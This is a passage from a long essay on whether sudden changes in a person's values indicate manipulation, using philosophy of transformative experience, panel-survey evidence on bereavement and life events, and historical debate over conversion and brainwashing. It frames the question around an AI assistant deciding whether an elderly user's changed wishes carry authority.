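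Some who agree with Frankfurt reply that victims of mind control lose the ability to reflect critically, which is a defect in their present state. Weimer answers that victims can keep this ability. A manipulator can make the implanted values so central that the victim judges everything else in her life by them and rarely thinks to question them.

Others take a middle position. Cyr holds that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be, because Beth's character is now a matter of luck for her. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* similarly concludes that a reversal of values may reduce blame without removing it. One of Cyr's arguments uses a series of cases that starts with Carl's snack. The subliminal message becomes a little more powerful in each case, until Carl is as much under the manipulator's control as Beth was. It is hard to find a step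 at which he goes from fully responsible to not responsible at all, so responsibility probably comes in degrees.

Most of this debate is about praise and blame, but Ruth's assistant has to decide whether her new wishes have authority. A court might hold Beth responsible for something she did after the brainwashing, while a trustee who had managed her affairs for years might refuse to treat her new wishes as hers. Anyone who speaks of value corruption already agrees with Mele about the authority of the new wishes, whatever they think about blame, because the idea depends on how the wishes came about. Frankfurt's supporters could still insist that an assistant should serve Ruth as she is now, since the old Ruth no longer exists. That position seems more reasonable when nobody has engineered the change.

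### Sudden changes that nobody engineered

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that the usual theory of rational choice works for medium decisions but breaks down for very small and very big ones. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a medium decision, and picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes as an example of a small one. A big decision changes the beliefs and desires on which a person bases all her other decisions, so she has no fixed standard for making it.

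Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways in which a life can change direction. *Opting* means knowingly taking an irreversible step that will transform you, while remaining aware of the life you turned down. *Converting* means adopting a new outlook, which need not be religious. Following William James, Ullmann-Margalit included people seized by love, ambition, revenge or patriotic devotion. *Drifting* means getting somewhere very different by small steps, none of which seems to decide anything important. A slow change is not necessarily a more reflective one. A person can opt in an afternoon, whereas drifting may take decades, yet the drifter probably thinks about the change least.

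The worked example in this literature, parenthood, comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul considers a woman who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Under standard decision theory, she should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. Paul allows her to use rough estimates, but argues that she cannot estimate the values even roughly.

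Paul borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary has read everything about colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks someone without children is in the same position, because having a first child teaches a parent something nothing else could. It may also replace the parent's core preferences with very different ones. Paul calls an experience that does both *transformative*. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, she located the change in the attachment between parent and child, which depends partly on the particular child. She left open whether a second child has the same effect.

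Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives their main replies. Someone who has brought up a much younger brother or sister has some idea of what parenthood is like. If everybody who looks into a mystery box comes away pleased, it is rational to look, even if none of them can describe what they saw. Paul answers that a person who chooses on those grounds is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her.

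All that matters for the warning sign is that parents' preferences often change quickly and hardly anyone thinks them corrupted. A birth would certainly set off a shift detector, because parents spend their money and evenings differently and stop seeing some friends, but every such alarm would be false.

Parenthood is also a problem for Mele's diagnosis. Few people reason their way into loving a newborn. Much of the change comes from touch, exhaustion and physical upheaval, so it largely bypasses the same capacities that the brainwashers bypassed in Beth. Mele can reply that most parents agreed to the change. But if Paul is right, they didn't know what they were agreeing to, and parents of unplanned children may not have agreed to anything. Their love for their children still seems legitimate.

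In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2020), Marcela Herdova draws the drastic conclusion from Paul's work that people cannot rationally and deliberately bring about a major change in their own values, because any such change is a transformative experience and they cannot access their reasons for it beforehand. As Cyr reports, Herdova adds that if manipulation reduces people's responsibility, so does every other major change of values. Cyr accepts the parallel but draws the milder conclusion that a wicked man who suddenly becomes good deserves some credit for his first good deeds, though less than a man who had worked to become good. This seems a fair judgement about credit, but it would still be strange for the convert's assistant to keep serving his old, wicked values.

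One could instead distinguish parents from Beth on the grounds that the dean wanted Beth to change and arranged it, whereas a baby has no such plan. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* examines such views and notes their usual difficulty, which is that a natural force might do to someone exactly what a manipulator does. Wei Dai's cosmic ray, for example, involves no manipulator. This difficulty is mostly theoretical for Ruth's assistant, because such events rarely lead people to change their wills, and someone who gains from a change is often easy to identify.

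### Why neither the earlier nor the later person can settle it

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. He had not wanted that life or wanted to become someone who liked it, but afterwards he approved of both. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there was a neutral way to say whether he chose well, because the answer depends on whether we judge by the values he had before the change or after it.

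The earlier man would judge the change by preferences it was going to remove, and the later man by preferences it had produced. The later man's approval is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Mele's selfish father, for example, was delighted with his new values. The earlier person's disapproval is no better as a test, because it would condemn the happy parent too. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who was due to inherit a fortune and feared that it would change him. He told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If thirty years later he were a contented landowner who asked her to forget this request, she would be in much the same position as Ruth's assistant.

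Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that all of a person's selves should have a say. The first part of his proposal deals with ignorance of the future. Nobody can look up their own later preferences, but they can find out how other people's preferences changed after the same experience, and treat the proportions as probabilities. The second part combines the selves in a weighted sum. In a simple version, the value of an option *o* is

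*V*(*o*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*o*),

where *u*ᵢ(*o*) is the score that self *i* gives the option and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that self.

We can apply this to the man who feared being boring, using invented scores out of ten. His past and present selves give parenthood 3 and childlessness 7. If he stays childless, he will keep giving childlessness 7. Suppose that nine in ten men like him come to give parenthood 9.5 and the tenth gives it 4.5, for an average of 9.

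| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | Weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Stay childless | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

He should stay childless if his future self gets half the weight, but have the child if it gets seven-tenths. The method shows what the disagreement is about, but someone still has to choose the weights.

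According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects to the sum on two grounds. First, it treats a person's future selves like a committee of strangers, when the question was how to see a transformed self as one's own. Second, it assumes the scores are on the same scale, although a new father's 9 and a bachelor's 7 may not measure the same thing. Pettigrew suggests a way of matching the scales, but it is still an open question whether any such method works.

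The proposal has the same weakness in Ruth's case as adding up Bob's ratings of conspiracy material. If the group that wants her savings takes the child's place in the table, the 9 becomes Ruth's score after the caller has won her over. An assistant could prevent this by giving no weight to a corrupted self, but it would first have to know which selves were corrupted. Pettigrew meant the sum to guide people making their own choices, and it can't also test whether a change is legitimate.

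### Slow changes that seem defective

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to doubt that a person's values are most trustworthy where they have changed most gradually. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for the wants that result when people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A girl who longs to be a doctor in a town where nobody will train a woman might change her mind without any single day making the difference, and at forty say sincerely that medicine never really suited her.

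Elster did not object to all adjustment of this kind. Someone may knowingly decide to care less about what is out of reach, as the Stoics recommended, and Elster called that character planning. Adaptive preferences differ because they form through a process the person neither chose nor noticed. The woman's judgement is bypassed about as thoroughly as Beth's, but over decades and perhaps without any manipulator. Elster also suggested distinguishing habituation from learning by seeing what happens when circumstances change back. If a medical school opened and the woman's old longing returned, her contentment had probably been resignation. If she had learnt something about medicine that put her off, the new school would make little difference.

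Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from 2001, covers both slow and fast manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* presents it as the most forceful version of a familiar strategy. The strategy starts with a manipulated person who seems not to be responsible, then argues that no one is responsible if prior causes determine all our actions. In each of Pereboom's cases, a man named Plum reasons in the ordinary way and kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to be selfish. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no difference between one case and the next that would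 make Plum responsible.

Pereboom's third case is instructive even if one rejects his conclusion about free will. The manipulation slows from moments in the first case to years in the third, and the slower pace doesn't obviously make Plum's values more his own. A detector of preference shifts would be useless here, because Plum never had other values to serve as a baseline.

But everyone gets their first values from an upbringing they did not choose. If that made values illegitimate, nobody would have any legitimate values to corrupt. Mele's remarks about small children suggest a possible difference between an ordinary upbringing and Plum's. An ordinary child notices what his behaviour leads to and adjusts it long before anyone would hold him responsible for much, so he has some influence over what he comes to value. A training as rigorous as Plum's could take that influence away.

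A slow change may also begin well and go wrong later. Weimer discusses Mele's example of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to become a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. When she later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, she can't. Mele says that she no longer governs herself with respect to that desire, although she chose to develop it. Even an assistant that knew exactly when and why her choices first changed would miss this loss of control.

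### Slow changes that people direct themselves

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a much better kind of gradual change. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. A student who finds classical music dull may enrol in a course on it because she suspects there is something there to love. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons. Callard thinks she acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something good that she expects to understand better later.

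This is also a reply to Herdova. If people had to grasp reasons fully before acting on them, nobody could deliberately acquire a major new value. But if a partial grasp is enough, a person can work towards such a value in stages, correcting her idea of it as she goes. Callard therefore doubts that people become parents in a single leap. She thinks much of the change happens over the years in which they learn what being a parent is. The would-be doctor and the music student might take equally long to change, and records of their choices might look equally smooth, but only the student was trying to acquire the values she ended up with.

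### Ammann's criterion

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, brings these questions together in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, so we need a way to tell them apart. Ammann, too, judges legitimacy by how the values changed rather than by what they became.

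The main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends several weeks listening attentively until he is no longer bored. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann's criterion is how far the person determined the process herself, including whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up after any concert, but the cult designed its methods to make it hard for Elsa to stop.

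A third listener, Finley, had no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplied a stream of videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either. Finley's conversion took a few weeks, about as long as Daniel's, so speed doesn't explain why it is more doubtful than Daniel's.

In one of several objections in the comments, a reader pointed out that people take on the values of every new group they join, because becoming the sort of person the group likes is easier than continuing to pretend. Few people direct this process, and it is mostly harmless. The same reader imagined a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. People take each pill voluntarily and could stop at any point, but each one makes the next more tempting. The change is gradual and self-chosen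 at every step, but it still seems to go badly wrong.

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person may sensibly want a change that she can't interrupt once it has begun. Parenthood is one example, as is everything Ullmann-Margalit called opting. Ammann conceded that the criterion would rule out some good changes, but thought that giving it up would risk much worse. A third reader objected to the whole project, arguing that people's ultimate values should never change, only their ideas about how to serve them. On that view, any real change in ultimate values is a loss, including the changes that many happy parents have gone through.

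Ammann offered the criterion as a starting point, and the pill case shows that it needs an addition, perhaps a requirement that the person's earlier values keep some influence over where the process leads. It still handles most of the cases better than speed does, because it explains what is wrong with both the fast and slow versions of what the dean did to Beth, and why the music student's change through ten years of listening is better than the would-be doctor's through ten years of giving up.

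### Speed as a clue to the process

Speed still bears on legitimacy, but only as evidence. Reflection takes time, so if Ruth ranked her grandson, her friends and her savings one way on Sunday and quite differently the next Sunday, she had little opportunity to examine the new ranking. That makes it more likely that something other than her own judgement produced it. To conclude that her values were corrupted, the assistant must infer that she reflected little on the change, and then that a change made with little reflection is corrupt. Both inferences can fail. Ruth may have done her thinking long before the change showed, like the chess player who joined the choir after a year of slow drift. And a change that owes little to reflection may have nothing wrong with it, as with new parents.

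Liberti's *Moral Paradigm Shifts* classifies changes in a person's morality as active or passive, abrupt or gradual, and peripheral or core. The dissertation treats these as separate dimensions, so a change can be abrupt without being passive. A shift detector is good at distinguishing abrupt changes from gradual ones, and may roughly indicate how much of a person's life has changed. It can't detect whether the person was active or passive, which is the distinction that matters most on both Mele's and Ammann's accounts.

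Speed also affects whether a change can still be stopped. By Ammann's standard, a person should be able to stop a change that is under way, and Ruth loses much of that ability if she transfers her life savings in the first week. Delaying the transfer would preserve some of it. But as Mele's selfish father shows, time to reflect does little to help someone who reflects under another person's influence. A week's delay would help Ruth if she spent it talking to her grandson or her friends, but if the caller kept telephoning, he would also have another week to influence her.

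## Longitudinal surveys: random fluctuation, grief and other life events

The number of false alarms depends on how much people's preferences change when nobody is tampering with them. The best evidence comes from longitudinal studies, in which the same people answer the same questions more than once. Some repeat a question within days to measure how much the answers vary. Others, known as panel surveys, have followed thousands of people for decades, with interviews every year or two, so they include many people's answers from before and after a bereavement, a birth or an earthquake.

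### Answers that change within two weeks

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting, and how much they drank before they fell ill. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that nobody would recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions.

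When these people judged the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their inconsistency partly reflected how hard they found the question. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. Their answers also varied more when a choice was close by their own standards, when they took many facts into account and, to a modest degree, when they thought for longer.

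Suppose a woman makes ten unrelated decisions a week, and noise of this size gives her a 10% chance of departing from her usual choice in each. She will make at least one out-of-character decision in about 65% of weeks, so a detector that reacted to single surprises would be useless. But she would depart from her usual choice in seven or more of the ten only about once in 2,100 years, or once in 22 years if the chance were 20%. So noise could easily explain a missed donation, but not the week in which Ruth reversed almost everything. This assumes that the ten decisions vary independently, but a fever or a sleepless night could affect all of them.

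Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, applied the models to 10,000 new pairs of patients, and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Pure noise would make sessions one day apart disagree as much as sessions ten days apart, so at least some participants seem to have drifted in how they decided.

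The researchers divided the participants at the median for steadiness of answers, and again for steadiness of the models fitted to their choices. The 147 people who were steady on both counts relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, as did 49 whose answers were steady but whose models were not. Another 55 gave unsteady answers although their models hardly changed. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both counts, and they kept weighing many facts but changed how much each one counted. The paper reports a strong correlation, 0.74, between this group's total change and the number of sessions. That is less impressive than it looks, because the total adds up squared changes from one session to the next and so can never fall. Errors in fitting a model to only 60 choices would also make it grow.

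The "moral change" of the title is a real development in someone's judgement, for instance through reflection, and Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow it. "Noise" is change that comes from tiredness, wandering attention or other morally irrelevant causes, and an AI should ignore it. The researchers could not tell the two apart from their data. A participant who relied on fewer facts in later sessions may have been tired and saving effort, or she may have started with a complicated view and discovered, by making choices, that only two of the facts mattered to her. Her choices could be identical in both cases, but an AI should learn from the early ones if she was tired and from the later ones if her view had developed.

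Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann had reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In this survey, the problem arose with real people whom nobody was trying to manipulate.

Models trained on one person's choices also made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. In three of four tests on the least steady group, errors became more frequent as time passed after training. The experiment was much larger than its predecessor, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had fewer than 50 participants. But laypeople choosing between imaginary patients may waver more than they would in decisions about their own money and friends, and two weeks is a short time for values to change.

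### How stable values are over years

Over longer periods, psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible ones such as power and achievement side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A common measure of stability is *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's standing on a value at one time and at a later time. It equals 1 if everyone keeps their place.

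Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. The average correlation between successive scores was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people in the top half for a value would still be there four years later, compared with half if the rankings were random. Some of the movement must be noise in the answers. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found values nearly as stable as personality traits over three years, and on some scales stability increased with age. The values of a woman of 71 are therefore probably more stable than those of the people in Vecchione's study.

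Averages like these hide large differences between people. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the teenagers studied kept their values in a consistent order, but that some were much less stable than others.

Four longitudinal studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change* showed that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. Ruth changed how she treated a charity, her grandson and her friends in the same week. One honest shift in priorities could explain all three changes, even though so much change at once looks like the work of an outsider.

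### Losing a husband or wife

Bereavement is a hard test for a detector because it is common, often sudden and usually not caused by anyone. Most of the panel evidence concerns life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10. These ratings show how large the upheaval is and how long it lasts, but they don't measure preferences, and a grieving widow may want the same things she wanted before.

Infurna, Wiest and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in life satisfaction when losing one's spouse*, used 28 years of data from the German Socio-economic Panel to follow 1,224 people who lost a husband or wife. Their life satisfaction averaged 7.06 five years before the death. It had fallen by 0.77 points by a few months before the death, then fell by another 1.09, nearly all of it in the three months afterwards. Over the next five years it rose by 1.47 points, to 0.38 below where it started.

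Much of the fall in satisfaction came before the spouse's death, presumably because many of the spouses were already ill. People whose satisfaction had fallen further beforehand tended to have a smaller fall at the death itself, and this pattern was typical of older people. An assistant that assumed that grief begins at the death would misread them. The fall around the death also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, twice the average fall, so some people barely changed while others became much less satisfied.

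Researchers disagree about whether the recovery is complete. Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, analysed twenty waves of German panel data and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt fully to widowhood. An earlier study by Lucas and colleagues, which Infurna and colleagues cite, found that adaptation could take up to eight years. The people who suffer most may also be the most likely to leave a survey, in which case the published figures understate the loss. Someone who observed a widow for only a year after the death would see what looked like a lasting change, even if she were slowly recovering.

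### Births, jobs and other transitions

*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) combined seven panels from four countries, with 196,256 people. It compared each person with themselves at times unconnected with the event and allowed for ageing. The table shows the change in life satisfaction in the first year after each event and the largest reliable change in a personality trait in the first two years. Both are in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing different scales.

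| Event | Life satisfaction | Largest change in a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a partner | −0.47 | Extraversion, −0.08 |
| Separation | −0.26 | Agreeableness, +0.08 |
| Marriage | +0.22 | Openness, −0.05 |
| Birth of a child | +0.16 | Openness, −0.09 |
| Unemployment | −0.15 | None |
| New job | +0.02 | Conscientiousness, +0.05 |
| Retirement | None | None |

Traits such as extraversion describe how people typically think, feel and behave, so they are only a rough stand-in for what people want. Even so, the figures are very small. Bühler and colleagues had pooled 44 studies for *Life events and personality change* and also found fairly small effects, though these were larger and more consistent for events at work than for events in love. Both analyses found that people become less open after marrying and more conscientious after starting a job. But when Haehner and colleagues used the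 earlier results to predict their own, the predictions did not match the overall pattern.

Research on values themselves supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies, some measuring values before and after an event and others measuring change over time alone. Depending on the group of values, education was associated with changes of 0.23 to 0.32 standard deviations, and time alone with changes of 0.28 to 0.46. War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94, on values such as security and tradition, but that estimate is based on three samples.

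These numbers warrant caution because the studies' results and the intervals between measurements varied greatly. The reported changes are also positive for every group of values, even groups that should move in opposite directions under Schwartz's model. This may be because the analysis ignored the direction of change, in which case random fluctuation would have pushed every figure above zero.

People's values may change little after an event partly because they had already changed before it. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, point out that people choose a new life partly because of their values, so their values may already fit it when it begins. For example, a questionnaire might find that the banker who resigns to teach has the same values a month before he leaves and a month after.

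The small averages don't refute Paul's claim that having a child may replace a parent's core preferences, though they seem to conflict with it. Openness is not a core preference, and an average can hide large individual changes. A mean change of 0.05 standard deviations could come from everyone shifting very slightly, from one person in twenty shifting by a whole standard deviation while the rest stayed the same, or from large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelling out. A detector would raise few alarms in the first case and many in the others. Estimating false alarms requires knowing how many people changed a lot, but these studies mostly report the average change.

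### An earthquake and the taste for risk

Bereavement and parenthood mostly affect people one at a time, but a disaster can affect a whole region at once. In *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018) used a Japanese panel survey in which the same people answered questions about risk before and after the March 2011 earthquake. Respondents said at what prices they would buy an imaginary lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen (the question is described in an appendix). The ticket pays 50,000 yen on average, so somebody who would pay only 10,000 yen for it dislikes risk more than somebody who would pay 40,000.

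A year after the earthquake, men who had experienced stronger shaking were more willing to take risks. The effect was almost the same size five years later. These men also gambled more, which suggests that the change extended beyond their answers about an imaginary lottery. The researchers found no such pattern among women.

The Japanese men's change after the earthquake is a good example of an innocent change that lasts. It shows that an assistant can't reliably tell grief or shock from corrupted values by waiting to see whether the change wears off. Many of the bereaved Germans would have passed that test, at least in part, but the Japanese men would have failed it. A detector with a fixed baseline could still have been flagging them in 2016.

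### What annual interviews hide

The Japanese survey can't show whether the men changed on the day of the earthquake or during the months of rebuilding. Most panel surveys have this problem, which makes it hard to tell how often innocent change is abrupt.

Hudde and Jacob (2023), in *There's More in the Data!*, used simulated data to show that yearly figures can hide rapid changes in satisfaction. They simulated 2,000 people, interviewed once a year from three years before a birth to three years after it, under three patterns of satisfaction. In the first, satisfaction rose and fell gently. In the second, it rose rapidly during pregnancy and dropped quickly in the following year. In the third, it fell abruptly on the day of birth. When they analysed the interviews by year, as most researchers do, the three patterns produced almost identical graphs. The yearly figures accounted for 90% of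 the variation in the gentle pattern but only 41% in the rapid one.

Their remedy uses information that many surveys already contain. Interviews take place throughout the year, so one widow may be interviewed a month after the death and another after seven months. Grouping people by month and smoothing the results captured about 95% of the variation in all three patterns. When Hudde and Jacob applied this method to the German panel, some changes were about twice as large as they appeared in yearly figures. There was a clear break at the death of a partner but none at the birth of a first child, because women's satisfaction began to climb around conception and declined after the birth. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) had likewise found that timing events to within three months instead of twelve showed more clearly how people adapt, especially to bad events.

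Measuring by month instead of by year leaves fewer people in each group. In *What You Need to Know When Estimating Monthly Impact Functions*, Brüderl, Hudde and Jacob (2025) studied first-time mothers in another German survey. The yearly method put the mothers 0.57 points above their expected satisfaction in the year after the birth, while the monthly method put them 1.99 points above it immediately after the birth, with no reliable effect after six months. But the plausible range for the 1.99 figure runs from 0.95 to 3.03, and only six women were interviewed in the month they gave birth. Mothers who had a bad time may also have postponed the interview, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

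Even perfect monthly averages would not show how individuals change. A hundred people might each be devastated on the day their spouse is diagnosed with a terminal illness, with some diagnoses coming three years before the death and others three months before. Their average satisfaction would then decline gradually for years, although each person changed in a day. The slow decline that Infurna and colleagues found before a death might consist partly of such sudden falls. A sudden change in the average is more informative, because it can appear only if many people change at about the same time (or if the survey reaches different kinds of people before and after). The evidence that bereavement changes people abruptly is therefore better than the evidence that parenthood changes them gradually.

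There is even less data on personality traits. The German panel measured them five times between 2005 and 2019, and one of the American panels did so only every eight or nine years. A person could adopt new priorities in a week, keep them for a year and drop them again without the surveys detecting the change.

### Conduct and stated values

An assistant sees payments, appointments and messages rather than questionnaires, and grief can change these immediately. A new widow stops buying food for two, cancels the holiday she and her husband had planned, and may have to live on a smaller pension. She may also put off seeing her friends, even if she is still fond of them.

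The bereavement studies above measured satisfaction and traits, not spending or daily activities, so their results do not allow a direct comparison between changes in conduct and changes in values. Conduct still seems to change more. A widow's spending on her husband's medicines stops within days of his death, while the reliable changes in traits in the two years after a partner's death were less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and even satisfaction fell by only about half a standard deviation.

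People are poor judges of how their own values have changed, so the assistant can't rely on simply asking her. Research on personal growth after a crisis used to rely on asking people afterwards how they had changed. *Does growth require suffering?* (2019) warns that this method is prone to many biases, and instead pools studies that followed people over time. Asking her for the reasons behind a particular decision, as Keswani and colleagues suggest, is probably more useful than asking her to judge her own character.

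Events like these are also common. In the American panel of people over 50 that Haehner and colleagues used, 2,968 of 23,846 people lost a partner within fourteen years of their first personality questionnaire, which is at least 0.9% a year. If each death set off a shift detector once, 10,000 such people would produce about 90 false alarms a year from widowhood alone, nearly as many as there were corrupted people in the invented example. Retirement, which 5,298 of the panel went through, would add about 160. It had no reliable effect on traits or satisfaction, but it almost certainly changes how people spend their time.

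Not every death or retirement would trigger an alarm. An assistant that reads the post would detect most of these events and could discount the alarms they caused. It would have less evidence for doing so if the cause were a diagnosis that Ruth had told nobody about. Discounting is also risky, because a man who looked for recently widowed women to exploit would start calling during the same months that the assistant was discounting alarms.

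## The historical record: sudden conversion and the dispute over brainwashing

Annual surveys can't show whether anyone changed overnight, but religious converts often say they did, and some can name the hour. Conversion also led to the closest thing yet to a real test of whether sudden change is evidence of corrupted values. In the 1970s, American parents whose adult children had joined new religious groups told courts and legislatures that their children had changed too abruptly to have done so freely.

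### Sudden conversion and slow preparation

The American psychologist and philosopher William James collected accounts of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). One of the most abrupt came from Alphonse Ratisbonne, a freethinking French Jew who was visiting Rome in 1842. After a morning of idle conversation, Ratisbonne stepped into a church while he waited for a friend, had a vision of the Virgin Mary, and came out a Catholic. But the friend, a keen Catholic, had earlier persuaded him, half as a joke, to wear a religious medal and read a short prayer. Ratisbonne remembered that he couldn't get the prayer out of his head for days, and that he dreamt of a bare black cross the night before the vision.

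James thought that much of this preparation happens outside awareness. On his account, each person has a central set of ideas they habitually live by, and conversion moves religious ideas from the edge of the mind into that set. New feelings can develop unnoticed for a long time and then emerge all at once. James suspected that some people are by nature prone to such sudden changes, while others go through the same change gradually and visibly. If so, the speed of a conversion depends partly on the convert's temperament, much as the chess player's switch to the choir looked sudden because he was so consistent.

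James also quotes Tolstoy's story of a man who lost his faith. The man had prayed every night since childhood. On a hunting trip when he was 26, his brother watched him kneel and asked whether he still kept that up. The man never prayed again. Tolstoy compared the brother's words to a finger pushing a wall that was already about to fall. A log of the man's evenings would show years of nightly prayer that stopped abruptly, with his brother's remark as the only outside influence.

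Anyone can claim hidden preparation after a conversion. A prayer that stuck in the mind and a bad dream are thin evidence that Ratisbonne had long been moving towards Catholicism, and they could just as well show that his friend's campaign was working. James also reported a finding that slightly supports treating sudden change as a warning sign. George Coe, a psychologist of religion, had found that people with striking conversions tended to respond more readily to hypnosis than people who had hoped for one in vain. People who change suddenly may therefore also be easier to manipulate.

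James judged a conversion by the life that followed, not by its speed or anything else about its origin. His view conflicts with that of Mele and Ammann, for whom the process is what matters, and it doesn't help an assistant that has to decide about a transfer this week. Converts did at least tend to keep their new direction. In a small survey of a hundred evangelical church members that James cites, 93% of the women and 77% of the men admitted to some backsliding, but only six people had given up the faith itself.

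### Fifty-five people who changed suddenly

Almost a century later, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca looked for living people whom a brief experience had transformed. An Albuquerque newspaper ran a story about their search, and they interviewed 55 of the readers who responded. *Quantum Change* (2001) describes these experiences, which typically lasted minutes or hours and took the person by surprise. Most of the 55 welcomed what had happened to them. C'de Baca and a colleague traced 30 of them about ten years later and found that the changes had lasted.

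Miller and C'de Baca also asked them to rank a long list of values twice, as they would have before the experience and as they would now. On average, the men recalled putting wealth first and adventure second before the experience, and now put spirituality first and personal peace second. A shift detector that compared the two rankings would flag the change, and so would one that monitored only bank accounts, since a man who stops caring about wealth may well start giving it away.

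These interviews show that people can change abruptly and permanently and be glad of it, but not how often this happens. People whom a sudden change had embarrassed or ruined had little reason to answer a newspaper story, and so did people whose new outlook faded within a month. The participants also ranked their old values from memory, often years later, and people who believe they have been reborn may exaggerate how bad they were before. Like the delight of Mele's selfish father, their gladness proves little by itself.

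### *Snapping* and its data

In *Snapping: America's Epidemic of Sudden Personality Change* (1978), Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman described sudden conversion as an injury. They argued that a moment of intense experience can break the continuity of a person's awareness and leave them hardly recognisable to family and friends. They thought that the rituals of some groups altered pathways in the brain, and called the result "information disease". Their examples included political conversions, such as that of Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who joined the armed group that had kidnapped her.

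The book also counted some departures as snapping. Relatives of group members sometimes hired a *deprogrammer* to argue them out of their new beliefs, often while holding them against their will. Some members resisted for days and then gave way all at once. Conway and Siegelman considered this the same mental event as joining. A detector built on their theory would flag both a daughter's joining a group and her sudden change of mind under deprogramming, and we would need evidence other than suddenness to tell which of the two was the corruption.

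Conway and Siegelman also allowed that some recruits changed gradually, but held that even these changes ended in an abrupt moment of transformation. This makes their theory hard to test, since almost anyone who joins a group can point to a moment when they decided to join. In 1966, the psychiatrist Leon Salzman had made the more definite claim that conversions that come from mental illness are more abrupt than those that come from maturing. He too treated suddenness as a warning sign, but of illness rather than manipulation.

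In 1982 Conway and Siegelman published results from a survey of former members, which they took to show lasting harm. The social psychologist Brock Kilbourne reanalysed their figures in 1983 and found no support for their conclusions. Some of the figures suggested to him that membership had done people good. In 1985 the psychologists Brendan Maher and Michael Langone replied that Kilbourne's statistics were faulty and that nobody could conclude anything from them, though they conceded that Conway and Siegelman had hardly analysed their data. Kilbourne stood by his results. In 1988 Lee Kirkpatrick reanalysed the data and found that Kilbourne had made several errors and used the wrong measures of correlation. He concluded that a proper analysis showed Conway and Siegelman had slightly understated the harm.

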